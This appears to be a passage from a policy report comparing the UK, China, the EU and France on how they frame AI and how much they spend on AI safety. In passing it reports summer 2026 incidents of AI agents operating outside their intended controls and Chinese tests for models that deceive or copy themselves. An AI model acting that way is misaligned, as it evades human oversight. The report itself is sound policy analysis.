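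Ministers often used both framings at once. In *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), Narayan said the institute worked with the national security community to ensure AI delivered "on its potential for UK growth". The department's targets show how awkwardly a safety body fitted into a growth ministry. Its annual report put the institute under the heading "technology you can trust", where the only headline indicator was the share of adults who had come across potentially harmful content online. That indicator would not change even if the institute found dangerous flaws in every leading model.

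The Strategic Defence Review, also from June 2025, treated AI mainly as a military asset. It recommended that the armed forces make much more use of AI and autonomous systems, and ministers promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", a network that would connect sensors to weapons so that commanders could find and strike targets faster. That is over four times the institute's funding, though the two sums may cover different periods. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) also confirmed that defence spending would rise to 2.6% of GDP from 2027 and gave the intelligence agencies another £600 million in real terms. Most of this money falls outside even the broad count of safety spending.

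Within one month, the UK government described AI as a source of growth, a weapon and a danger, and set a separate budget for each.

### The institute's funding

The government has announced the institute's money in lump sums, mostly without saying how much it will spend each year:

| Year | Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Taskforce, which became the institute | £100m | Initial funding, no annual split |
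| 2025 | Spending Review settlement | £240m | Several years from April 2026 |
| 2025 | Alignment Project grants | About £15m | Several years, shared with partners |
| 2026 | Additional funding for the institute | £120m | Not stated |

Adding the rows does not give a reliable total. The Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. Companies, charities and Canada's AI safety institute contributed to the project's first £15 million, so only part of it is British public money, and that part may come out of the UK institute's main budget. SC Magazine UK reported that the institute also runs a fund for research into controls that let people monitor and interrupt AI systems acting on their own.

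Annual figures for the institute are estimates. The 2025 Spending Review covered three years of day-to-day spending and four of investment. Spread evenly, the £240 million would come to £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million over four. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies roughly £60 million at October's exchange rate.

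The Treasury did not specify a period for the extra £120 million, so it could double annual funding or raise it by less. Spread over the two financial years from April 2027, it would add £60 million a year. Over four years, it would add £30 million a year. Ministers may also change the plan before most of the money is paid out, since the next spending review is due in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026).

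### The October 2026 package

John Healey, Burnham's Chancellor, announced the £120 million on 24 October, four days before his first Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists it with three other security measures: a biosecurity initiative, a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents to defend computer systems, and a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up all the itemised sums, which the government had not presented as a total:

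| Item | £ million | Narrowest count that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Narrow |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Middle |
| Vulnerability centre | 70 | Middle |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Middle |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | None |
| AI research and procurement | 60 | None |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | None |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | None |
| Chip design academy | 18 | None |
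| AI challenge prize | 15 | None |
| **Total** | **621** | |

Safety spending is £120 million, or about 19% of the package, on the narrow count and £415 million, or about 67%, on the middle count. The broad count is the same as the middle one because none of the items funds military testing.

The 67% figure is generous because it includes £65 million from the biosecurity initiative for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medicines against them, which would be useful even if nobody used AI to design a virus. It also includes the Cyber Shield's £25 million fund for British AI and cyber security companies, which looks as much like industrial policy as defence. Without those two sums, the middle count falls to £325 million, or 52%.

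These percentages also assume that every item covers the same number of years. Only the AI Economics Institute's £23 million has a clear period, which is three years. If the AI Security Institute's money lasts two years and the Sovereign AI Fund's lasts four, the narrow share of first-year spending would be higher than 19%.

*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Healey announced more funding on Budget day: £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools. These sums raise the itemised total to £685 million and the middle count to about 70%. The narrow count falls slightly to 18%, or rises to 23% if the new unit's monitoring of AI agents counts as research on how AI fails. Koopman put the whole package at more than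 £700 million, so it probably includes other items.

Journalists interpreted the package differently. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes the money as "largely geared towards" defence against health and security threats. The headline of Koopman's article in the business newspaper City AM says Healey was betting on AI to boost British tech firms. Both readings are fair, because the Treasury treated security as a condition of growth. It argued that the economic opportunities "will only be realised" if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. It also said that security spending would give investors the confidence to build in Britain.

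### Why the money came in 2026

The argument that growth depends on security cannot explain the timing, because ministers had been making it since January 2025. They were also still interested in growth. In March 2026 Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves, promised the fastest AI adoption in the G7, according to the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*. In August Healey launched a £100 million competition for British AI companies, which the government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* presented mainly as a way to drive growth and improve services.

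The summer's incidents with AI agents are the most obvious trigger for the package, but they seem to explain only part of it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the incidents had put pressure on governments to act. The new agentic unit looks like a direct response, and on 12 October officials were already planning for a major incident involving AI agents. However, the unit accounts for less than 6% of the package. The biosecurity initiative is four times as large as the unit, although the best-known incidents involved computer systems, not pathogens.

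Worries about AI and hacking predate the summer's incidents. In April 2026, the security minister said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws and that the institute had tested it (UK government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). The same month, the UK government (2026) promised another £90 million for cyber resilience over three years. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, linked AI to national security in a speech reprinted by Caithness Business as *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026). SecurityWeek described the Cyber Shield in early July, before Burnham took office, so the summer's incidents cannot have inspired that part of the package, although they may have helped it win money.

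*UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) describes another scare in October, when software flaws known as PHP2Shell pushed government websites across Europe offline in the week of the announcement. The outages probably helped ministers win support for the package, but they are unlikely to have determined the sums, since the Treasury usually settles most of a Budget well before the final week.

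The change of government could have mattered in several ways. Burnham moved the institute into the office that serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, feared that the reorganisation would cause a year's delay, or about three generations of AI models, but the institute got a large increase within months. Healey had been defence secretary when the government published the 2025 defence review, so he may have been unusually receptive to security arguments. But Narayan had already been answering for AI in Parliament under Kendall, so only his rank had changed.

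In his own explanation, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, published on 12 October, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament passed laws to protect child workers during the Industrial Revolution, but that they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors to enforce them. He wanted the state to have similar expertise in AI, and said the public was right to expect the government to take recent warnings from AI companies and their employees seriously. The comparison overstates the institute's powers, since it has over a hundred technical staff but, unlike the factory inspectors, no laws to enforce.

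The most plausible account is that officials had planned much of the cyber work before the summer, the incidents made it urgent, and the reorganisation gave its supporters better access to the Prime Minister. The evidence does not show how much each contributed to the institute's £120 million. None of the three can explain the earlier £240 million, which ministers promised in June 2025, a year before the incidents and the change of government. That promise came only four months after the institute was renamed, but the money was part of the growth plan, and ministers had called the institute essential to that plan before the renaming.

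## China: development and security in one strategy

Chinese leaders usually combine growth, defence and protection from AI, whereas British ministers mostly wrote about them in separate documents. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, lists development and security together as one of the country's core principles. Industrial plans for a single sector also combine the two. In one passage of CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, officials promise both to select 1,000 model companies and to strengthen "safety and security governance capabilities".

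China's leaders have treated AI as an opportunity, a weapon and a danger since at least 2017, which makes China hard to place in a comparison that assigns each government only one of these views.

### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and covers accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that would be awkward to translate into Chinese because both names would normally use the same word.

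The official idea of national security is also very broad. Xi Jinping's "holistic" approach extends it to cyberspace, AI, biosecurity and public health (The Diplomat, 2025). In a May 2025 white paper, the government called the people's security its ultimate goal and political security its "fundamental task", according to Beijing Review. Political security means keeping the Communist Party in power and preserving the socialist system. The current five-year plan puts it at the top of the security agenda and includes the security of "ideology".

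In the same white paper, the Chinese government (2025) objected to "overstretching" the concept of national security. It was presumably criticizing foreign governments that restrict trade on security grounds, but few governments apply the concept more broadly than China's.

Protective security framing usually means protecting the public, but in China it also means protecting the Party. For example, a fake video of a burst dam could cause a deadly panic. Chinese officials can treat both that video and a fake video of a Party leader that could cause only embarrassment as *anquan* problems, and use the same rules against them.

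### Four documents, 2017 to 2026

China's first national AI strategy was the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by the State Council, the central government's executive body. The second major plan, usually called "AI Plus", is the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The legislature adopted the current five-year plan in March 2026. The latest general defence white paper was released in July 2019 (China Daily, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, 2019).

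| Document | What the government wanted from AI | Risks and remedies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan | World leadership by 2030, economic growth, stronger defence and social stability | Job losses, privacy violations and harm to social ethics; testing and supervision |
| 2019 defence paper | Modern armed forces able to compete as warfare changes | Falling behind other militaries |
| 2025 AI Plus plan | Rapid adoption in science, industry, consumption, welfare, governance and global cooperation | Opaque models, false answers and bias; monitoring and emergency response |
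| 2026–2030 five-year plan | Productivity, technological self-reliance and "intelligent combat forces" | Data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches; registration, assessment and risk management |

In 2017, the State Council saw AI as both a possible threat to social order and a way to maintain it. It hoped AI would let officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. In 2025, it wanted more AI in policing, in the control of online information and in "maintaining and shaping national security". Building an AI system to detect unrest could therefore count as security work in China even if nobody had checked how often it was wrong.

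The economic side of the strategy has become more practical. In 2017, the State Council wanted research breakthroughs and set up an office in the science ministry to carry out the plan. In 2025, it put the National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planner, in charge of AI Plus. It aimed for 70% adoption of the newest smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. If the choice of agency reflects how a government sees an issue, this change suggests a shift towards economic framing.

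AI Plus has no military section, but the five-year plan does. The plan calls for faster work on unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and on ways to counter them. Janes, a defence publisher, describes this as prioritising "intelligentised" warfare.

The defence paper treats AI mainly as a military asset. It states that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" but says little about how military AI might fail, and it predates ChatGPT by more than three years. An arms control white paper of November 2025 has a new chapter on emerging fields that covers AI, outer space and cyberspace, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*. But that paper is mainly about the rules China wants for all countries. It also repeats the government's position that its defence policy is "defensive in nature", according to the Chinese state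 broadcaster CGTN (2025), which does not help an outsider work out what the army is building.

### More attention to risk

China's current five-year plan has much more on AI safety than the previous one, which referred only briefly to AI safety technology. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's review of all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, notes that earlier reference, so it slightly exaggerates in saying that AI safety has entered a five-year plan "for the first time". The new plan calls for stronger registration of algorithms, security assessments, and risk management throughout an AI system's life. It also covers monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

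The only specific dangers named in this passage of the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The passage does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The newsletter calls general wording sensible in a document that has to last five years. This is fair, but general wording also leaves ministries free to decide which risks deserve money.

At the same legislative session, Li Lecheng, the industry minister, said AI must be "used by, serve, and remain under the control of people". Two delegates who lead cybersecurity companies warned about hacking by AI agents and asked for more use of AI in cyber defence. Their warnings may be correct, but their companies would also benefit from spending on it.

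The Chinese government already paired development with security in 2017, so a change in framing does not explain the growing attention to risk very well. The technology, however, had changed a great deal by 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan was the first since today's kind of AI became popular, and the first since the United States and its partners restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Xi's interest probably mattered too, since the plan's language on risk management closely follows remarks he made in April 2025 to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body.

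### Civilian research for the armed forces

China's policy of moving technology between civilian and military organisations is usually called military-civil fusion in English. In the 2017 AI plan, the State Council asked universities, companies and military manufacturers to communicate regularly, share research facilities and work to common standards. It wanted civilian scientists to take on major defence projects and military technology to move into civilian industry.

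The five-year plan continues the policy under the heading "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". It calls for major infrastructure to meet defence requirements. It also calls for better ways for the armed forces to adopt new civilian technology and to tell civilian suppliers what the military needs. For example, a university could develop a way to recognise objects in poor light for self-driving cars, and a military buyer could then ask it to adapt the method for drones.

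The policy sets up channels that people still have to use, rather than giving the army automatic access to everything a Chinese company makes. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined military contract notices from 2023 and 2024. They found universities and newer private companies winning AI contracts alongside the traditional state-owned arms makers, so at least some of the channels work.

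American officials want much the same from their own technology companies, as the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google and others show. But Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and sued when the government punished it, both of which would be much harder for a Chinese company.

This arrangement also affects how outsiders count safety work. A civilian laboratory's method for making image recognition more reliable could both prevent car crashes and help a drone find its target. The research would belong in the narrow count of safety spending if the laboratory studied how models fail in general, but only in the broad count if it tested one military system. Outsiders could rarely tell which kind of research it was from the project title alone.

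### Which safety measures concern the model

China's most detailed official account of AI risk is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2024 by TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee. The framework separates flaws in the technology, such as models that nobody can explain, from dangers in how people use it, such as crime and help with making weapons. It also considers the possibility that a future AI system could acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people.

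A revised version in September 2025 added the prevention of loss of control to the framework's principles and introduced a method for grading risks by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. Most of the framework concerns model behaviour or misuse, although it also covers AI's influence on public opinion. The framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

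The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding but vague. In October 2025, legislators added an article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. In it, the state promises to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk assessment and safety supervision. The first two promises are industrial policy, and the article sets no test that a model has to pass. According to the newsletter, legislators will probably keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, and a comprehensive AI law does not seem imminent.

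The strictest requirements concern content. Companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document on how to carry out this assessment. The document, which later became the basis for a national standard, lists 31 risks in several groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The others cover discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

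Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit discourages developers from making a model that avoids every difficult subject. Developers are also told to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for these dangers.

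Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Labels can protect people from fraud and help officials trace political rumours, but they do not make the model itself safer.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's closest equivalent to an AI safety institute. It debuted in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, and connects existing bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. One of its main jobs is to represent Chinese researchers in discussions with foreign institutes. Because it is a network without a large testing staff of its own, its creation may not have added much to safety spending.

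Some of the most relevant technical work takes place elsewhere. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of whether leading models could assist with cyberattacks and biological weapons, deceive people or copy themselves. These tests clearly belong in the narrow count. The government publishes lists of the AI services it has registered, but not their security assessment results. Separate rules cover incident reporting.

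### What is known about spending

No official figure exists for Chinese public spending on AI, let alone on AI safety. Outsiders have produced several estimates, each covering something different. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold estimated how much individual government research programmes spent on AI. They had to base the military part, $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion, largely on assumptions.

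*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, identified 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 public military purchasing records from 2020. In June 2025, Bank of America analysts forecast that Chinese organisations would invest $84 billion to $98 billion in AI that year, more than half of it from the government. The largest figure, cited in Glišin's *Artificial Intelligence in the Security Strategies of the USA and China* (2025), comes from a market research company.

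| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Arnold | Public AI research, 2018 | $2.0–8.4 billion |
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | Military purchases of AI systems, per year | More than $1.6 billion |
| Bank of America | Government capital investment in AI, 2025 | About $56 billion |
| Glišin | "Budget for AI", 2025 | $119.3 billion |

Glišin's figure is the least useful. He presents it as money that China allocates to AI but gives no method. His figure for the United States, $470.9 billion, is about 44% of the defence budget that the Senate committee recommended for 2027, so it cannot be government spending on AI. Both totals must be mostly private money.

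The other estimates cover different activities (paying scientists, buying military software and building data centres), so they do not contradict one another. But safety's share of spending would depend heavily on which estimate was used as the total. A hypothetical $50 million Chinese safety programme would be 2.5% of the lowest estimate of public AI research spending and about 0.09% of the government investment in Bank of America's forecast.

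The amount spent on safety is even harder to find. The five-year plan promises a risk management system without giving its cost. Central ministries, provinces, state laboratories and universities can pay for relevant work, while companies pay for many of the tests that regulators require. The military publishes very little about its research.

The word *anquan* also makes safety spending hard to measure. A grant for "large model *anquan*" might pay for training a model to refuse requests for instructions on making a virus, questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, or both. The same researchers could do both kinds of work with the same methods, so even someone with access to every budget would have to decide how to divide their salaries. Even the government may therefore be unable to calculate a precise safety share.

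### What comparisons of the texts show

Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023), in *Narratives of Tech Wars*, coded 15 Chinese AI documents as part of a wider project on China, the United States and the EU. They found that the documents described AI mainly as a technology for transforming the economy and society, and much less often as a threat or a security matter. The documents seldom mentioned the United States directly. The researchers' overall impression was that AI attracted a lot of attention but was "not fully securitized".

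The results are preliminary, and two of the researchers' choices probably made the documents look more focused on the economy. Most of the documents came from civilian ministries, standards bodies and think tanks, and none came from the defence ministry. The researchers also put economic and social uses of AI into one category, separate from security. Chinese officials often describe surveillance and policing as "social governance", so the researchers may have counted some uses of AI for political control as economic and social.

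In their word-association study, Guo and Zhang came closer to the opposite conclusion. They inferred from the link between *anquan* and "stability" that *anquan* in practice means keeping social order. But "stability" scored only slightly higher (0.242) than "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights" (0.225). All three words are rare in the Chinese texts, so one extra paragraph could have changed the ranking. The scores are almost as good evidence that Chinese officials connect *anquan* with testing as that they connect it with social order.

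Their other finding is more convincing. The terms with the strongest links to other well-connected terms were "generated content", "labelling" and "content" in the Chinese texts, and areas of use such as education and employment in the American texts. This matches the Chinese rules, which are much more specific about what a model may produce than about its capabilities.

In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu compares documents that the US and Chinese governments published in July 2025. American officials wrote about technological supremacy, while Chinese officials proposed shared global rules. She argues that both governments wanted control and influence, and that China uses cooperative language abroad while keeping tight state control at home. Her short essay gives little evidence about motives, but it is a useful warning against judging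 Chinese policy by the documents written for foreigners.

### Safety work or political control

Central attention to security has plausibly increased safety work in China. Xi talked about AI risk in April 2025, and similar language appeared in AI Plus that August and in the five-year plan the following March. The economic planner then promised to speed up work on a system for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. Five-year plans influence budgets and officials' careers, so ministries have a reason to take AI risk seriously. Regulators can also delay a product, as they did with Baidu's chatbot, which the American testing centre can't do.

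Chinese regulators set pass marks that companies must meet for politically unacceptable answers, but offer only guidance on deception, self-copying and loss of control. The case that these measures serve mainly political control rests on this difference. It fits the priorities of a government that calls political security its fundamental task, but it could also arise because regulators find it easier to check an answer than to measure a hidden ability. The difference therefore does not prove that they care only about control.

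Both accounts can be partly right, because a system built for censorship can also serve other purposes. A regulator that already requires 2,000 test questions could add several hundred on pathogens and hacking without a new law. The tests would still have a serious weakness, because they measure whether a model refuses, not what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. People can often remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

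This matters especially in China because the government promotes models that anyone can download. In AI Plus, the State Council wanted universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. In the British institute's tests, some of these models were only months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. Chinese regulators would learn little from a refusal test about what a skilled attacker could do with them.

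## The European Union and France: civilian rules with defence left out

China's plans deal with factories, policing and the armed forces together, but the European Union separates them. This is mostly because its treaties give it wide powers over the common market but leave national security to member states. The EU's main AI law therefore treats AI as a product that companies sell across borders, and leaves out military use.

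### One law with a large exception

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets stricter rules for riskier uses. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. For "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing borrowers, developers must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them for large-scale dangers and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers.

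*Article 2* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. In the preamble's *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, legislators reasoned that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that public international law is a more appropriate framework for lethal force.

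The French company Mistral does both civilian and military work. In autumn 2026 it published the weights of its most advanced model, Mistral Large 4. *Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi ?* (Rakt, 2026) presents the model as a way for France to find and repair software flaws without relying on American or Chinese technology. Mistral also has a three-year agreement with the French armed forces, which want its tools to analyse data, support staff work and speed up decisions, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making*.

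Suppose that an employer, an army and a police force each adapt the same Mistral model:

- The employer uses it to rank job applicants. This is a high-risk use, so the strict rules will apply from December 2027.
- The army uses its version only to summarise intelligence reports for commanders. The AI Act does not cover that version, even though a mistake could get someone killed.
- The police borrow the army's version to analyse criminal records. Law enforcement is not an excluded purpose, so the police have to make sure that the system complies.

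The exception therefore depends on how a system is used, not on who built it. Mistral still has to follow the rules for general-purpose models because it also offers its model to civilians. The army benefits somewhat from this, but civilian tests are unlikely to show how well the model performs on intelligence reports.

The boundary is less clear in practice than in this example. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis, argues that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to distinguish from public security. An intelligence service and a police force may use the same system to look for terrorists, and a government that wants to avoid the AI Act's paperwork has a reason to describe the work as national security. Judges could narrow the exception, but only after someone brings a case.

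### Two plans, three weeks apart

The EU's strategies are divided in the same way. On 19 March 2025 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published a white paper on European defence readiness. It puts AI in one of seven priority areas for military capability, together with quantum technology, cyber operations and electronic warfare. The white paper frames AI as a military asset and calls for building and buying more. The Commission said the plan could mobilise up to €800 billion, most of it from letting member states borrow more for defence.

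Three weeks later the Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, which has no military programme. France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes, says in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the plan rests on two arguments. One is that AI will raise productivity and make Europe more competitive. The other is that AI affects the balance of power between states, so Europe needs it for its security, sovereignty and democracy. The plan's five areas of work (computing infrastructure, data, skills, adoption and simpler regulation) all fit the economic argument.

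The EU's spending figures mix targets with actual budgets:

| Item | Amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €200bn | Target for public and private AI investment |
| Fund for AI gigafactories | €20bn | Part of InvestAI, for very large computing centres |
| European Defence Fund, 2021 calls | €1.2bn | EU support for all kinds of defence research and development |
| FaRADAI | Up to €18.5m | EU support for one military AI project |

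In November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe now plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*. A year earlier, the Cour des comptes cautioned that carrying out the EU's announcements depended on its next long-term budget, which member states had yet to agree.

These figures do not show what share of its AI spending the EU as a whole devotes to safety. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which pays the office's staff from a general administrative budget and funds much of its technical work through wider digital programmes. Research on AI safety is also spread across programmes with broader aims. But even if the EU spent €100 million on AI safety, which is a generous assumption, that would be only 0.5% of the gigafactory fund.

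The defence figures come from AI CERTs, a training company, and are several years old. FaRADAI aims to make military AI more robust and less dependent on large amounts of data. Its grant is about 1.5% of the 2021 total and belongs, at most, in the broad count of safety spending. Other projects may also include testing, so this is not an estimate of the share of the fund spent on safety.

### The delay of 2026

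The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*, a law amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
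| Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Part of the official case for the delay was that companies should have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. Companies had been worried about the August date because too few of these were ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Their worry was reasonable, since a hospital supplier told to make its software "accurate" needs to know how accurate it must be and how to measure that.

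The other argument for the delay was competitiveness. The Cour des comptes describes a growing awareness that the EU's rules could hold back innovation and adoption compared with less regulated markets, and simplification was already part of the 2025 action plan. The lack of standards does not explain why legislators delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months instead of, for example, requiring basic testing in the meantime. Someone rejected for a job by a faulty system in 2027 will have less protection than the 2024 law originally provided for.

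But legislators did not follow the growth argument on every point. They added the two bans and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They also loosened a privacy rule to help safety testing, making it easier for companies to process personal data when checking a system for bias. The National Law Review is right to warn companies against treating the changes as a broad pause.

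### Is security entering civilian regulation?

Daniel Mügge, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) that security concerns were moving into rules that used to be about commerce. Other researchers had noticed that governments increasingly seek security by regulating companies instead of acting directly, for instance by requiring telecoms firms to protect their networks. Mügge pointed to the reverse effect, in which politicians who come to see a technology as a security matter expect market rules to provide security too, so there is "more security in regulation".

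He used the draft AI Act to ask whether the EU should regulate AI mainly with its military implications in mind, and whether a security alliance with the United States should come before Europe's own approach to AI. He called the debate undecided, which was reasonable because he finished the article before ChatGPT was released.

The documents of 2025 and 2026 show military concerns changing strategy more than law. The Commission now justifies AI investment partly by the balance of power, and its defence white paper treats AI as a capability that Europe lacks. The AI Act still excludes purely military systems, and its main changes in 2026 concern deadlines, intimate images, bias checks and enforcement. They do not include exemptions for strategically important companies or new rules on defence suppliers, which one would expect if military concerns had come to dominate the law.

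*How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) finds a similar gap in four other areas: microchips, foreign subsidies, joint industrial projects and critical raw materials. The Commission presented intervention as necessary to protect the single market, which won over businesses that might have opposed it, but securitization "outpaced formal legal change". Tight budgets and disagreements between member states held it back. The study does not cover the AI Act, but the same obstacles apply to AI.

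Mügge's claim holds up better if security includes protection of the public. The final AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These are security concerns, even though the Act regulates products and has nothing to do with winning a war. *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution* (Chander and Gürses, 2024) takes a more critical view of the same trend, arguing that the EU's digital agenda strengthens securitization through projects that serve the armed forces and law enforcement. The paper's concern is what the EU builds, so the AI Act, which excludes military AI, does little to address it.

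The alliance question has turned out differently than Mügge's wording suggested. In 2023 *Injecting Security into European Tech Policy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), called for Europe to work more closely with the United States on technology because both opposed Russian aggression and Chinese authoritarianism. By 2026 European leaders were using security as a reason to depend less on American companies. In June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said the domestic intelligence service would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision, and that France could not accept new strategic dependencies in digital technology, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026).

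American pressure may still have affected the AI Act. A report from the French Sénat follows its section on the Act's staggered timetable with one on American lobbying that "weakens Europe". But lobbying by companies that want fewer rules is commercial pressure, and would probably have happened even without a military alliance.

### France: an agency for armies and an institute for tests

France has followed the same division at home. Its first AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, concentrated on research. The second, from 2023 to 2025, was supposed to spread AI through the economy. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, the government announced a third phase to make France an AI power. *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), its strategy document, talks about "taming" AI and presents a new evaluation institute, INESIA, as a way to create trust. Safety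 thus had a place in the growth strategy because people who distrust AI will be slow to use it. The government had some reason to worry, since 64% of French people in a 2025 survey cited by the Cour des comptes felt negatively about AI.

The defence ministry already had its own agency for defence AI, AMIAD, which it set up in May 2024. AMIAD's *Défense et IA* (2024) gives its mission as bringing AI into the armed forces faster, or in short to "put AI into production", to increase their "operational superiority" and make the ministry's daily work more efficient. In the parliamentary hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), the armed forces minister said the army had to keep pace with AI or fall behind.

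| | AMIAD | INESIA |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Build and deploy military AI | Test AI models and study their risks |
| Oversight | Armed forces minister | National security secretariat and economy ministry |
| Legal form | Government service created by decree | No legal entity of its own |
| Staff | 105 in January 2025, with a target of 300 by 2026 | Researchers and engineers from four existing bodies |
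| Money | About €300m a year | €36m planned in total |

At €300 million a year, AMIAD would spend INESIA's entire planned budget in about six weeks. The €300 million figure comes from Lecornu, then armed forces minister. Research Professional News' *Amiad will house 300 technical and research staff* reported that this spending would account for all of the €2 billion France had promised for defence AI from 2024 to 2030, which roughly matches the €2.1 billion that seven years at that rate would cost.

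The comparison is a little unfair, since AMIAD buys computers and builds software while INESIA mainly runs tests. AMIAD's work must include some testing, because soldiers will not keep using software that fails. But the agency does not publish a separate figure for testing, so France's safety spending, broadly counted, is unknown.

AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told deputies that risk-taking was one of the agency's founding principles. In the transcript, Theatrum Belli's *Audition du directeur de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense* (2025), he says that people who reinvent how they work must accept the risk of making mistakes. He was talking about working methods, not faulty weapons, but his attitude is still very different from that of an institute whose job is to find mistakes.

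### Has INESIA had money of its own?

INESIA's four members are ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science institute; LNE, a measurement laboratory; and PEReN, a government centre that studies digital platforms. When INESIA opened, LNE (2025) said the institute had the support of France 2030, the state's investment plan. But the Cour des comptes found that by 30 June 2025 the government had not committed or paid any of the planned €36 million, or chosen an organisation to manage it.

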